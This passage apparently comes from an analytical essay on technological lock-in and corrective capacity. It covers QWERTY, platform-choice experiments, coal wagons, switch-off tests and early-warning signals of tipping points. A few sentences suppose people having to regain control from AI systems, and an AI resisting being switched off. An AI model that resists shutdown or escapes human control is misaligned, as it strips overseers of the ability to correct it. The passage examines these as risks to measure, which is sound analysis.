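A small disadvantage could still matter. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak's layout 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster than QWERTY. Such an advantage would normally win customers in a market without barriers. Kay also calculates that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. Puffert concludes that QWERTY is probably somewhat less efficient than the alternatives, but that retraining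 everyone would cost more than it gained.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for a baseline in a 2009 laboratory experiment, where they could decide in advance which option was better (described in HKUST 2010, from the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked). Eighty people in groups of four chose between two platforms. Players were of two types, like buyers and sellers, and each gained from having more of the other type and fewer of their own on the same platform. Each market ran for 15 rounds, and in the first five only one platform was available, usually the inferior one.

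In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, players never got stuck on the inferior platform in any of the 60 markets, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY* (2009). Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more, it had 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck was more theoretical than real. A follow-up by Hossain, Minor and Morgan, *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

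The experiment left out much of what David and Arthur had described. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs did not include gains that build up as people learn by using a technology. Players also did not have to learn new skills when they changed platforms.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, replicated the result and then showed that it was fragile. They raised the reward a player gets on the inferior platform when both players of the other type are there but the other player of their own type is not. Nobody earns this reward once all four players are on one platform, so standard theory predicts that raising it will make no difference. Yet in one version of the game, the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten rounds. These groups did not settle on the inferior platform either. In the final set of rounds, 27 per cent of players changed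 platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs.

A group's ability to correct a bad start can therefore depend on one detail of its incentives, even when experimenters know the right answer and can run the game many times. Historians have neither advantage, but they can sometimes estimate a baseline from costs, as in Puffert's account of the small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. One economic historian calculated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Mine owners held many of the old wagons, and regulations protected them, so the railways could not profitably replace the wagons until the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Another historian defended the wagons as suited to small deliveries, but later evidence suggested that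 few customers had benefited. The wagons are stronger evidence of costly lock-in than the keyboard.

### Delays, costs and switch-off tests

When nobody can measure the two rates, the time between noticing a harm and remedying it can serve as a partial substitute. Only time has to be measured, and dividing this delay by the harm's doubling time gives the ratio that determines how far the problem grows. Some delays are very long, as when Waikato Māori lost land under an 1863 act and received a settlement in 1995. Average delays can mislead, however, because harms still awaiting a remedy have no end date, and leaving them out makes correction look faster than it is.

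Correction delays can help rank risks, since a harm that doubles several times before people can correct it deserves more attention than one that barely grows in that time. They support a forecast only where people have fixed the same kind of problem many times, as with common software flaws. People would have no such experience to draw on in a first attempt to regain control from AI systems.

The cost of reversal measures how hard it would be to undo a choice, and tracking changes in that cost can reveal lock-in as it forms. In the 1890s a manufacturer could still change a keyboard cheaply, but typists were investing more and more in QWERTY. The measure is useful for ranking similar options, such as power stations that might be closed. It is a poor basis for a forecast, because even a cheap reversal may never happen if the people who would pay for it can block it. It also can't be applied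 to an ice sheet that no amount of money could restore within a lifetime.

People can also test whether they can do without a system by switching it off or replacing it for a while. Pedersen and colleagues did this when doctors in Norway went back to performing colonoscopies without AI, and the General Services Administration did it with keyboards. Such tests come closest to measuring corrective capacity, because people have to use that capacity. A hospital that cannot manage a day without AI is more dependent than one that can. Repeated tests would therefore support a ranking of hospitals, and could support short-term forecasts for each one.

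A planned test is easier than a real emergency, when many hospitals might lose the same system at once. Doctors who pass today may retire before their hospital needs them. Switching off an AI system that cooperates shows little about what would happen if it resisted.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point. The earlier model of a society with a point of no return shows the same slowing. When new damage arises at 4 units a year, half of any small extra damage disappears in about 8 years. If the rate rises to 4.9, just below the society's peak rate of correction, this takes about 25 years.

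When a system recovers more slowly, its measurements fluctuate more (higher variance) and each one resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Researchers can look for both changes without knowing the system's limits, so the method seems attractive when corrective capacity is unknown. But in a society where each recovery takes 25 years, researchers would need a very long record to see the trend, and a sudden jump from 4 to 6 units would give no gradual warning.

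The method also produces many false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined data from a simulated population, from water fleas in a laboratory tank and from an ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They simulated 500 records from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two.

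| Data | False alarms when the method catches 90% of transitions | Transitions caught when false alarms are held to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 25% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 5% |
| Ice core | 93% | 5.4% |

These error rates are a bigger problem when real transitions are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 systems is approaching a tipping point and the method has the same error rates as it did for the simulated population. Among 10,000 systems, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 4,850, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Boettiger and Hastings did better by comparing how well the two models fitted the data. This comparison made no errors on the ice-core simulations, but at the same 90 per cent detection rate it still gave false alarms in 35 per cent of cases for the water fleas and 55 per cent for the simulated population.

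Real collapses have been no easier to predict. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, and the study tested how well different measures of it distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, variance scored 0.53, autocorrelation 0.38, and a simple fall in average temperature 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but in the team's simulations a year of data was also too short to give a reliable signal, which took about 1,600 days.

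Laboratory systems can give better results. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports no false warnings in checks on a heated device that can suddenly start vibrating, although the warning came later when conditions changed faster. Outside the laboratory, *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that slowing down does not precede every abrupt shift and also occurs in some systems that do not shift. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with several interacting parts, the warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

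Slowing recovery might help rank many similar systems that have long, frequent records, such as lakes or fisheries. It cannot support a forecast for a whole society, which has one history, patchy data and causes of harm that may change within months. In the bee study, average temperature gave a better warning than either sign of slowing recovery, which suggests that where the harm itself is visible, it is simpler to measure it directly.
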